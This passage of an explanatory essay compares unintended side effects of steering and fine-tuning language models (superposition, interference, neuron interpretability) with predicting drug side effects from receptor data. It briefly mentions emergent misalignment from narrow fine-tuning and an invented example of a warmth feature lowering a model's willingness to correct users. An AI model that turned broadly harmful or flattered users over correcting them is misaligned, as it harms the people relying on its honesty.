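The last column shows how a threshold can remove the errors. The network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Only A's reading stays above zero. It is too low, but longer vectors would correct that.

The threshold fails when A and C are present together. Each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the network misses both. B lies between them and gets 0.31 from each. After the subtraction it still reads 0.31, so the network detects B even though it is absent. The threshold also fails when an intervention is strong. If someone raises A to 3, the readings of B and E rise to 0.93, far more than the threshold can remove.

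Real models have many more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, positive or negative, so changing one feature usually shifts the reading of another only slightly. But the average squared overlap is 1/4,096, so the squared shifts over N features sum to about N/4,096. With 409,600 features the sum is 100, compared with 1 for the intended change. The square root of 100 is 10, so the unintended changes together are ten times as large as the intended one.

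A threshold also limits side effects here, as long as the steering is weak. Suppose all the other features start at zero and readings below 0.05 have no effect. Raising one feature by one would then push about 280 others above the threshold, and raising it by three would push about 59,000 above it. These figures assume random directions, which trained networks don't have, so they are only an illustration of why side effects could grow much faster than the strength of steering.

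This explanation assumes that features combine by addition and that a longer vector means more of the same feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples in ordinary language models. One steering vector produced four different behaviours at four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

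Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the directions a model uses for its own features may not do the same, though Hewitt argues that vectors obtained by the usual methods are no more natural. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but it is unclear how often a developer would find one by accident. Dot products are a reasonable first estimate of interference. A later section compares estimates from a model's internals with the measured side effects of steering.

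### Why training makes features overlap

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the standard explanation for why training produces overlap even if it causes errors. They trained very small networks on artificial data. Each network had to compress a set of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, using a ReLU at the end.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often each was absent. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, evenly spaced as in the example above.

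The reason lies in the error that training reduces. For a network without the ReLU, the error is roughly

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where W_i is the vector that stores feature i, I_i is the feature's importance, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Storing a feature shrinks the first sum, and overlap increases the second. Without a ReLU, an extra feature never brings enough benefit to pay for its interference. With one, negative overlaps cost nothing as long as only one feature is present, and subtracting a constant first deals with small positive overlaps. The network then pays mainly when features collide. If five features are each absent 90% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 8% of inputs, so storing all five is worthwhile.

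Language has a vast number of rare features. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, very few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, but a model that can represent him predicts better when one does. A model of limited width therefore has a reason to store many rare features in overlapping directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), restating the toy model, explains that the overlaps grow as the model compresses more features into the same space.

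Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a transformer trained on text, though a small one, with a single MLP layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting that "E" follows "IN". But its strongest direct connection from "IN" makes "utions" more likely, and since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, that connection can only make the predictions worse.

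Changing one part of the model changes many behaviours because the model cannot set its connections one by one. Storing each connection between tokens, features and outputs separately would take about 331 million numbers, but the model has only 2.9 million. Connections therefore share numbers, and improving one connection alters others.

In normal use this does little damage. Other paths through the model outweigh the push towards "utions", and removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats. But steering or retraining the model could weaken those other paths, and a connection that had never mattered might then affect the output.

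Interference may also differ between models. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained pairs of small networks on the same task from different random starting points. The weights that were useful for the task were similar in both networks, but those that came from interference differed. The researchers call this result preliminary. If large models behave the same way, an interference side effect found in one model would not reliably predict what happens in another, even if the same company trained both on the same data. Side effects from shared use should carry over better, since both models need the useful weights.

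### One feature, many uses

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that makes the word "John" more likely both for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for unrelated questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Altering this neuron to make the model worse at discussing password cracking could also make it worse at discussing the Bible. Moving directions further apart would not help, because both answers use the same direction.

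Some representations have far more uses than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, privileged set that a model can use for many purposes. The model can report their content in words, keep it active on request and reason with it. Changing one of these representations could affect any task that uses it.

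Shared use and interference can both be written into one estimate. Let w_kj be how strongly behaviour k depends on the reading of feature j. Leaving thresholds aside, raising feature i by one changes behaviour k by

w_ki + Σ w_kj (f_j · f_i)

where the sum runs over every feature except i. If k is not the behaviour that the developer meant to change, w_ki is the spillover from shared use and the sum is the spillover from interference.

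Suppose, in an invented example based on the warm chatbots, that a politeness feature lowers a model's willingness to correct the user, with a weight of −0.5. A feature for "the user is wrong" also affects that willingness, with a weight of 2, and its direction overlaps with the politeness direction by 0.016. Raising politeness by one changes the willingness to correct by −0.5 through shared use and by about +0.03 through interference. Making the two directions perpendicular would remove the interference but leave the −0.5 effect.

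A single overlap between features matters much less than a feature that several behaviours rely on heavily. Interference becomes serious when thousands of small overlaps add up in the same direction, or when a few features overlap much more than expected by chance.

### What a training step does to other behaviours

Fine-tuning doesn't push along a chosen direction, so it needs a different calculation. Let θ stand for all the model's weights and B_i for a score that measures behaviour i. The gradient ∇B_i lists how fast the score rises as each weight increases. A plain training step to raise behaviour i moves every weight in proportion to its entry in that list:

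Δθ = η ∇B_i

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a small step, the change in any other behaviour j is approximately its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

ΔB_j ≈ ∇B_j · Δθ = η ∇B_j · ∇B_i

The dot product of the two gradients therefore determines the spillover. Training i raises j if the product is positive and lowers j if it is negative. Swapping i and j leaves the product the same, so under plain gradient descent, a step that trains warmth should change accuracy by as much as a step of the same η that trains accuracy changes warmth.

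The coupling between two behaviours is the same whichever one is trained, but the side effect can be much larger relative to the intended change for one than for the other. For example, suppose a model has two weights, where behaviour P has the gradient (3, 1) and behaviour Q has the gradient (1, 1). The dot product is 4. With η at 0.01, a step that trains P raises P by 0.10 and Q by 0.04. A step that trains Q raises P by the same 0.04 but raises Q by only 0.02, so the side effect is twice the size of the intended change.

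The dot product also connects fine-tuning to features. Consider a single layer of weights and one input for each behaviour. Let h and h′ be the activations that enter the layer for the two inputs, and let δ and δ′ be the directions in which the layer's output would have to move to raise each score fastest. By the rules of calculus, the layer's contribution to the dot product of the gradients is

(h · h′) × (δ · δ′)

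so training one behaviour affects the other through this layer only if the two inputs produce overlapping activations and the two behaviours call for overlapping changes in the output.

The first factor, h · h′, can be large because the two inputs share features or because their different features interfere. A feature present at strength one in both inputs adds 1 to h · h′. Two different features add only their overlap, typically about 0.016 in magnitude in 4,096 dimensions. If each input has fifty active features and none in common, there are 2,500 of these overlaps, but many cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.8, positive or negative. That is less than one shared feature adds, so on this estimate, large side effects of fine-tuning are more likely to come from shared features than from random overlap.

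In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had already acquired in the original training. Their cases included emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. If fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing functions, other behaviours that depend on those functions are likely to change too.

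This symmetry holds for plain gradient descent, which developers rarely use. The common method, Adam, scales each weight's step by the recent history of that weight's gradients. That history depends on which behaviour is being trained, so the coupling need not be equal in both directions. The derivation also covers only one small step. Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change as it proceeds, so two behaviours that are uncoupled at the start may become coupled later.

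### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Much of the early evidence for superposition in real networks came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like this, editing one would disturb an arbitrary set of behaviours, and nobody could predict which ones from what the neuron mainly responds to.

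In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, and had helped make the original case for superposition. He argued that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

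Cammarata also rebuilt InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, without making it larger or changing its training data. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, so one might cover many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. These neurons did not combine unrelated things, although the superposition account suggests they would.

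A developer who edited a neuron that responds to cars in general could anticipate side effects on other cars and test for them. If the neuron also responded to something unrelated to cars, she would have no reason to test for side effects there.

Some of the connections are still surprising. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

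For language models, the main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting the poles separately makes sense because, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows, in the usual kind of MLP they respond to roughly perpendicular input directions and add opposite vectors to the residual stream. But a neuron with one job per pole can have two jobs in total, and changing its output vector changes both, so the per-pole figures understate how many jobs an edit to a whole neuron can affect.

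Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His estimate could be right even if the 90% figure is too, because knowing what each neuron does is much less than knowing what hundreds of thousands of them do together.

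*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gave stronger evidence for the claim. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. The study also found some neurons with unrelated functions.

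The 92.2% figure comes from one model. To check whether the pattern holds elsewhere, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if each neuron has a clear job, a large model uses very many of them at once. The study did not test whether 90% of poles have one main job.

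Other groups have reached similar conclusions using different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, few of them active at once. Researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders largely because neurons seemed too mixed to study.

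Earlier studies had mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, looked at what it adds to the stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron, for example, adds only "John", though it would look like a mixture of computer security and the Bible if judged by what makes it fire.

### What cleaner neurons would change

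If these findings hold up, edits to individual neurons should cause less interference than researchers expected, and more of their side effects should make sense in hindsight. Steering would benefit less, because developers usually add a steering vector to the residual stream, where overlap is harder to avoid. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be perpendicular to one another, even if each neuron has a single, clear function.

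Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. These two claims are compatible because superposition only requires more features than dimensions. As the title *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates, a neuron that responds to unrelated things is a separate matter.

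Different behaviours would still share components even if no directions overlapped. The John neuron, for example, adds a single concept but is used for two unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. Deleting the fact would therefore require altering many clean, meaningful components, and other facts that depend on the same concepts could change as well.

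## How well do receptor data predict a drug's side effects?

To predict a drug's side effects, researchers must first identify the receptors it binds at the doses people take. From these they must work out which brain regions will respond, and then how that response will change behaviour. Mistakes at one step carry into the next, so researchers who miss a receptor also miss its effects.

### From the drug to its receptors

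The appetite suppressant fen-phen left the market after many patients died. The body turns part of it into norfenfluramine, which activates the 5-HT2B serotonin receptor and causes heart valve disease. To catch such problems early, companies test new compounds in the laboratory against a panel of proteins known to cause side effects.

Lounkine, Keiser and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Prediction and Testing of Drug Activity on Side-Effect Targets*, tried to predict the results of such tests from chemical structure alone. Their program compares a drug with all the molecules known to bind a given protein, and calculates how likely that much resemblance would be by chance. They ran it on 656 approved drugs and 73 proteins associated with side effects, which makes about 48,000 possible pairs. The predictions fared as follows:

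| Outcome | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| All predictions | 1,644 |
| Already in the public database that the program used | 403 |
| New predictions | 1,241 |
| New, and confirmed by private databases | 348 |
| New, and confirmed in the laboratory | 151 |
| New, with an ambiguous laboratory result | 65 |
| New, and disproved in the laboratory | 478 |
| New, and never tested | 199 |

The main result, that about half of the tested predictions were right, combines the private databases with the 694 laboratory tests:

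(348 + 151) / (348 + 694) = 48%

This favors the program, because the databases could only add successes. Predictions they didn't confirm went to the laboratory or remained untested. Laboratory tests alone confirmed 151 of 694 predictions, or 22%. In *Computer Model Successfully Predicts Drug Side Effects*, a press release from the University of California, San Francisco, Bole gives the figures 1,241, 348 and 151 but leaves out the 694. Dividing the 499 confirmed predictions by the total of 1,241 gives 40%, although Bole writes "half of the time".

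Even 22% is better than guessing. The drugs acted on an average of seven of the 73 proteins, or about 10%, including targets that researchers already knew. All these percentages concern binding. Nobody had tested how often the program predicted side effects, although the press release implies that it did so half of the time.

Lounkine and colleagues did examine side effects, but only ones that doctors had already reported. They searched the records of 2,760 drugs for side effects that were unusually common among drugs with a given target. Of the 151 hits from the laboratory, 82 could help explain a reported side effect. The best example is chlorotrianisene, a synthetic oestrogen that causes stomach pain. The program predicted that it would bind COX-1, an enzyme that aspirin also blocks, and a laboratory test confirmed this. In blood from six volunteers, the drug was about as effective as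 indomethacin, a known COX-1 inhibitor, at stopping platelets from clumping. Blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach lining, so it is a plausible cause of the pain.

The researchers could not say how many targets the program had missed. Astemizole, for example, binds at least five serotonin, histamine and dopamine receptors that the program rejected because it used the wrong electric charge for the drug.

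*A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations* (Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the same company, Novartis, measured the effects of 1,958 drugs using 200 assays, each for one protein. For 937 of the drugs, the researchers also estimated the concentration of free drug in patients' blood at the highest approved dose. They divided the concentration at which a drug has half its maximal effect on a protein by this blood concentration. The median ratio was 2.4 for intended targets, 80 for off-targets already in the literature, and 353 for newly discovered ones.

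Under the occupancy formula, c / (c + K), a drug with a ratio of 2.4 would occupy 29% of its target, and one with a ratio of 80 about 1%. Much of the extra binding that laboratories detect is therefore probably too weak to matter in patients. But there are many exceptions. Sutherland and colleagues counted 1,201 off-target activities with a ratio of 10 or less, and more than half of these were new.

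Even drugs considered selective bind other receptors to some extent. Citalopram, the SSRI in Crockett's harm experiments, also inhibits the histamine H2 receptor at 0.35 micromolar and the dopamine D1 receptor at about 4 micromolar. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that the H2 inhibition may contribute to the drug's digestive effects.

They also checked the links between proteins and side effects that pharmacologists rely on when they interpret such tests. They had enough data to test 719 of the links proposed in three earlier reviews, and found no statistical support for about 64% of them. Some of the unsupported links may still be real, because few of the drugs acted strongly on certain proteins. The team's own search found several plausible links, including one between the dopamine D3 receptor and gambling, which fits the experience of Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists.

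Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a drug's raw potency at a protein was associated with side effects more often than its potency relative to its blood concentration. This is hard to reconcile with the occupancy argument, since a drug cannot act at concentrations it never reaches. The result may partly reflect crude side-effect records, which generally omit severity and frequency.

Newer programs make many more predictions, but their success rates are no easier to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Driven Small Molecule Repurposing via Off-Target Prediction and Transcriptomics* (2023) lists 27,371 predicted interactions for 2,766 approved drugs and reports that laboratory experiments confirmed 63% of them. That percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because the remaining predictions are unverified and may be correct.

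Laboratory panels also have gaps. They typically cover about 70 to 200 proteins, according to *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* (2026), and *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues* (2023) notes that companies have no standard list. The gap is especially large for kinases, a family of more than 500 human enzymes. *The Missing Enzymes* (2025) counts only 20 of them in the most recent recommended panel.

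### From receptors to brain regions

If a drug's receptors are all known, one might expect it to change the brain most where those receptors are. *In vivo mapping of pharmacologically induced functional reorganization* (Luppi, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) compares maps of receptors with maps of drug-induced changes for ten drugs, including anaesthetics, psychedelics such as LSD, and the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin).

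The receptor maps showed the density of 15 receptors and 4 transporters across the cortex, based on PET scans, which use radioactive tracers, of more than 1,200 people. The drug maps showed how each drug changed a region's functional connectivity, which is how closely its activity rises and falls with that of other regions. They came from 382 scanning sessions with 224 other people.

The researchers divided the cortex into 100 regions. If X is the table of receptor densities in each region and Y is the table of drug effects, their method looks for weights u and v that maximise

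covariance(Xu, Yv)

The analysis finds the mixture of receptors whose map best matches a mixture of drug effects. Two pairs of mixtures accounted for about 85% of the covariance between the tables, although only the first pair remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Each drug's effects matched the maps of several receptors or transporters, and each of those maps matched the effects of several drugs.

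Some of the matches made sense. Methylphenidate's effects followed the map of the noradrenaline transporter, which it blocks, and those of MDMA (ecstasy) followed the maps of the serotonin and dopamine transporters. Ketamine acts mainly by blocking the NMDA receptor, but its effects only weakly matched that receptor's map, so the map would have been a poor guide to which regions would change. Luppi and colleagues point out that a drug's effects can spread from the regions where it binds to connected regions, and that most of these drugs bind several receptors.

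When the method was fitted to some brain regions and used to predict the others, its predictions correlated with the measured values at about 0.5. The method had already been fitted to data on all ten drugs, so this does not test how well it would predict the effects of a new one. It also cannot distinguish a drug that activates a receptor from one that blocks it.

Simpler comparisons have been more encouraging. The review *From neurotransmitters to networks* (Lawn, Howard and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of seven compounds in which changes in blood flow matched the receptors each compound was known to affect. In another analysis, of 22 pooled datasets, the effects of THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, followed the map of the CB1 receptor gene but not that of the related CB2 gene.

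Predictions also depend on the quality of the receptor maps. Many studies map the activity of a receptor's gene rather than the receptor itself, because PET tracers exist for only some receptors. Lawn and colleagues report that the gene map and the PET map agree very well for 5-HT1A, moderately for 5-HT1B and 5-HT4, and weakly at best for 5-HT2A. The two maps do not agree at all for the serotonin transporter, because neurons in the raphe make the protein but much of it ends up on their distant axons. The serotonin networks of Salvan and colleagues relied on gene maps, so their results for 5-HT1A deserve more confidence than those for the other receptors.

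A receptor map also leaves out how a drug changes the levels of other signalling chemicals. Noori, Mervin and colleagues (2018) gathered data on these changes for 258 drugs from more than 3,000 published studies of rats, in *Systemic neurotransmitter responses to clinically approved and experimental neuropsychiatric drugs*. The studies used microdialysis, in which a fine probe collects fluid from a brain region so that researchers can measure its chemicals. Dopamine rose in most of the regions where researchers had measured it, whichever drug the rats had received. A drug aimed at another system may therefore affect behaviours that depend on dopamine, even if it binds no dopamine receptor.

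Similar drugs can have different effects. Paroxetine and citalopram are both SSRIs, but they changed rats' brain chemistry in clearly different ways. Part of the reason may be that paroxetine also affects noradrenaline and acetylcholine. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the median similarity between drugs was 0.43 within a therapeutic class and 0.33 between classes.

Noori and colleagues concluded that a drug's protein targets reflect its chemical effects better than its therapeutic class does. The advantage was slight, because the typical target was about as informative as the typical class and only the best targets did better. The targets were computer predictions, since laboratories had measured only about 1.7% of the possible interactions. The database of drug effects contained 2.6% of the possible combinations of drug and brain region, and covered only immediate effects.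 Months of treatment can have different, sometimes opposite, effects on brain chemistry.

### From brain regions to behaviour

The evidence is weakest for the last step, the link to behaviour. Luppi and colleagues did not try to connect their maps to behaviour. Salvan and colleagues found correlations between receptor networks and behaviour, but these do not show what would happen if a drug changed one of those networks.

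Lawn and colleagues studied patients taking interferon-alpha, a drug that promotes inflammation, and compared each patient's brain changes with a map of genes involved in brain inflammation. The closeness of the match predicted depressive symptoms four weeks after treatment began. But the prediction required scanning patients who were already taking the drug, so it could not be used to decide whether to start treatment.

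Other researchers try to predict clinical effects directly from receptor data, without including brain regions. In *Data-Driven Taxonomy for Antipsychotic Medication*, McCutcheon, Harrison and colleagues (2023) tried this with 27 antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia and related conditions. They collected the drugs' affinities for 42 receptors from 3,325 binding studies. They then set aside one drug at a time, fitted a model to the other 26, and used it to predict the excluded drug's scores for 13 side effects and three measures of benefit.

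With all 42 receptor affinities as input, the model did not do significantly better than chance (p = 0.30). The researchers then sorted the drugs into four groups by receptor profile, and the model did beat chance when it used only each drug's group as input (p = 0.008). Less detail probably helped because 26 drugs are too few to estimate the separate effects of 42 receptors.

The groups' side effects differed in ways doctors would recognise. Drugs that block muscarinic receptors, which respond to acetylcholine, tended to cause metabolic problems such as weight gain. Those that mainly block dopamine receptors tended to cause movement problems like those of Parkinson's disease. But a model based only on these groups must make the same prediction for every drug in a group, and the muscarinic group includes both clozapine and quetiapine, whose risks are quite different.

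### A score for six antipsychotics

In *Genetic inference of on-target and off-target side-effects of antipsychotic medications*, Elmore, Sadik and colleagues (2025) examined six antipsychotics, which together bind 68 receptors, and 80 of the drugs' reported side effects. They calculated a score for each combination of drug, receptor and side effect. They used genetic data to link receptors to side effects, so they did not need to know which brain regions were involved, or whether an effect arose in the brain at all.

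The method, called Mendelian randomisation, uses DNA variants that make the gene for a receptor slightly more active. Which variants a person inherits is largely a matter of chance, so comparing people with and without such a variant is a little like running a randomised trial. If those who have it also weigh more, the receptor probably affects weight. Elmore and colleagues also checked that the same variant probably caused both differences, since two neighbouring variants, each causing one difference, could produce a false link.

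For each receptor, they divided the variant's effect on the trait by its effect on the gene's activity. The result, β, estimates how much the trait changes as the gene becomes more active. A drug's score for a side effect can then be written as

score = Σ β · p · (1 + log₁₀ q)

where the sum runs over the receptors that pass the genetic tests, p is how tightly the drug binds each one on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 4.5, and q adjusts for differences in dose between drugs.

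The score probably gives weak binding too much weight because p is logarithmic. A drug binds a receptor with a p of 4 a thousand times as tightly as one with a p of 1, and at low concentrations it would occupy a nearly thousand times larger share of that receptor. But the receptor with a p of 4 counts only four times as much in the score.

Elmore and colleagues compared their scores with published clinical ratings, which combine how often a side effect occurs with how severe it is. In this table the ratings run from 1 (minimal or rare) to 4 (severe or very frequent):

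| Drug | Weight gain: rating | Weight gain: score | Neutropenia: rating | Neutropenia: score | Blood pressure: rating | Blood pressure: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clozapine | 4 | 1.12 | 4 | 1.59 | 3 | 17.80 |
| Quetiapine | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 14.50 |
| Olanzapine | 3 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 | 6.93 |
| Aripiprazole | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.47 | 2 | 5.55 |
| Risperidone | 3 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.74 | 2 | 3.57 |
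| Paliperidone | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 1.19 |

The score correctly ranks clozapine highest for weight gain, but it ranks aripiprazole above risperidone and paliperidone, even though aripiprazole causes the least weight gain of the six drugs. Clozapine also correctly ranks highest for neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells called neutrophils. The other five drugs all have the lowest clinical rating for neutropenia, yet quetiapine's score is more than twice paliperidone's. The score matches the clinical data best for blood pressure, where it ranks all six drugs in the right order.

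The scores do not match the clinical data for constipation. Clozapine can slow the gut so severely that patients die, but the scores do not reflect this. Elmore and colleagues suspect that clozapine acts on opioid receptors for which the databases have no measurements.

Clozapine's first places are weaker evidence than they seem, because it also has the highest total score of the six drugs. A method that did little more than count its many receptors might have put it first too. The explanation for neutropenia is also doubtful. The abstract attributes it to receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, but the GABA receptor the researchers single out contributes only 0.09 to clozapine's score of 1.59, while the serotonin receptor 5-HT1B contributes 1.24. The databases had no figures for how tightly the drugs bind GABA receptors, so the researchers used a default value.

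Scores for different side effects are not comparable. Clozapine scores 17.80 for blood pressure and 1.12 for weight, but this does not mean that it affects blood pressure more than weight. The method can help a doctor choose between drugs when one side effect is the main concern, but it cannot rank the side effects of a single drug.

Nor can it reliably say whether a drug will raise or lower a trait. There are three main reasons:

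- The genetic data measure the activity of the receptor's gene, but the drug acts on the receptor protein. For about 30% of genes, the two kinds of measurement disagree about the direction of an effect. Protein data were available for only 2 of the 68 genes.
- Having more of a receptor is not the same as activating it. The result also depends on how much of the natural chemical is present, and some of these drugs are partial agonists, which activate a receptor weakly and can block stronger activation.
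- A variant changes the receptor slightly throughout life, while a drug changes it abruptly in an adult. The body may adapt to the first and not the second.

Elmore and colleagues therefore ignored the signs when they added up the scores. If a drug raised weight by 0.5 through one receptor and lowered it by 0.5 through another, its total would be 1 even though the two effects cancelled out. A high score for blood pressure could mean that the drug raises it, lowers it, or has effects in both directions.

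### The intended receptor or the others?

Elmore and colleagues also asked whether the side effects came from the drugs' intended targets, which they counted as three dopamine and two serotonin receptors. In their results section, 44 of the 80 side effects had genetic support, and 36 of those came mainly from other receptors. The abstract gives 36 supported side effects, and a later passage gives 28 that came mainly from other receptors. By either count, other receptors were the main source of about four fifths of the supported side effects. The totals for clozapine also differ, at 27.4 in the results and 57.5 in the abstract, but it ranks first in both.

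This evidence suggests that most of the drugs' side effects come from binding to unintended receptors. But these six drugs bind far more unintended receptors than intended ones, so we would expect the unintended ones to cause a large share of side effects even if every receptor were equally likely to cause them. Three of the five intended receptors had evidence of causing a side effect, compared with 26 of the 60 unintended receptors that remain after excluding three that researchers suspect of contributing to the benefit. The dopamine D2 receptor, the main intended target, was linked to the most side effects, with 11. The logarithmic scale for binding may also inflate the contribution of receptors that the drugs hardly occupy.

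Lipinski and Reaume (2022), in *Phenotypic screening of low molecular weight compounds is rich ground*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their company, Melior Discovery, had tested more than 300 compounds in various animal models of disease, and about a third showed a benefit that nobody had predicted. Where they could determine the cause, it was the compound's action on its original target about 90% of the time. They compared this to pleiotropy and cited He and Zhang's finding that most pleiotropic genes have one function with many uses.

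The 90% figure may not apply to side effects in general. Melior sells this kind of screening and benefits if new uses come from known targets, because such drugs are easier to develop. The compounds were also unusually selective, because all of them had reached clinical trials or were candidates for them, and chemists had already worked to reduce their action on other proteins. Finally, Lipinski and Reaume counted benefits, and harmful effects could have a different mix of causes.

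The way Lipinski and Reaume counted may matter even more. They left out cases where they couldn't determine the mechanism, and they say that the target behind an off-target benefit is often unknown. A benefit that comes from the original target is much easier to trace, since researchers already know that target. The excluded cases therefore likely include a disproportionate number of off-target effects. Lipinski and Reaume also accepted circumstantial evidence of a mechanism and gave no breakdown of the cases.

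A larger study offers firmer evidence that intended targets cause some side effects. Minikel and Nelson (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, matched the listed side effects of 567 drugs with genetic data on the drugs' targets. A drug had 2.0 times the odds of a given side effect if variants in its target's gene were associated with a very similar trait. They excluded side effects that resembled the disease being treated, because these could have produced a false link. *Phenotypes associated with genes encoding drug targets are predictive of clinical trial side effects* (2019), which matched side effects to traits only by organ system, found a weaker effect. Outside the organ the drug was meant to treat, a genetic link raised the chance of a side effect from 15.6% to 22.4%.

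Genetic evidence about a drug's targets is useful for predicting some side effects. Minikel and Nelson found 40 drugs whose targets had a genetic link to tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat, and tachycardia was a listed side effect of 31 of them. The genetic evidence did not significantly help predict several other kinds of side effect.

Minikel and Nelson found no correlation between the number of genetic associations a target has and the number of side effects it causes. Shared use can therefore help predict which side effects a drug will have, but counting a target's uses does not predict how many.

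None of these studies gives the share of side effects that each cause produces across all drugs. That share probably depends on how selective the drugs are. Clozapine binds dozens of receptors, so it can act imprecisely in more ways than Melior's compounds could. The two causes can also occur together. Elmore and colleagues link histamine receptors, including H1, to weight, blood pressure and white blood cells. An antipsychotic that binds H1 as an unintended target is acting imprecisely, but it may change several traits because the body uses H1 for all of them.

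## How well do a model's internals predict the side effects of steering?

Developers who steer a language model know which vector they are adding, but not how it will change the model's answers. According to Ong and colleagues, they usually find out by steering the model and then testing a few other behaviours. In 2026, several researchers instead tried to predict the side effects from the unsteered model, with partial success.

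### Building a steering direction

To build a steering direction, developers write pairs of prompts that differ in one behaviour. For conciseness, one prompt in each pair might call for a brief answer and the other for a long one. They run both prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ is the activation for the prompt that expresses the behaviour and h⁻ is the activation for the prompt that suppresses it. Random differences between the prompts tend to cancel out, while consistent ones remain. Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs for each behaviour, took the activations at the last token of each prompt, and scaled v to length one. They then added v to the residual stream at every token, with a strength α. A negative α suppresses the behaviour.

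The average also keeps unwanted differences that are consistent across the prompts. If all the concise prompts are also more casual, v will contain some casualness, and steering with it will be imprecise. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured a similar problem in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli built directions for four emotions from recordings of ten speakers, and found that about a third of the apparent similarity between these directions came from the speakers' voices.

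Side effects also depend on the strength of steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that they generally grow with the intended effect. On the two models it examined, any steering method that had a larger intended effect than a written instruction in the prompt also caused more side effects.

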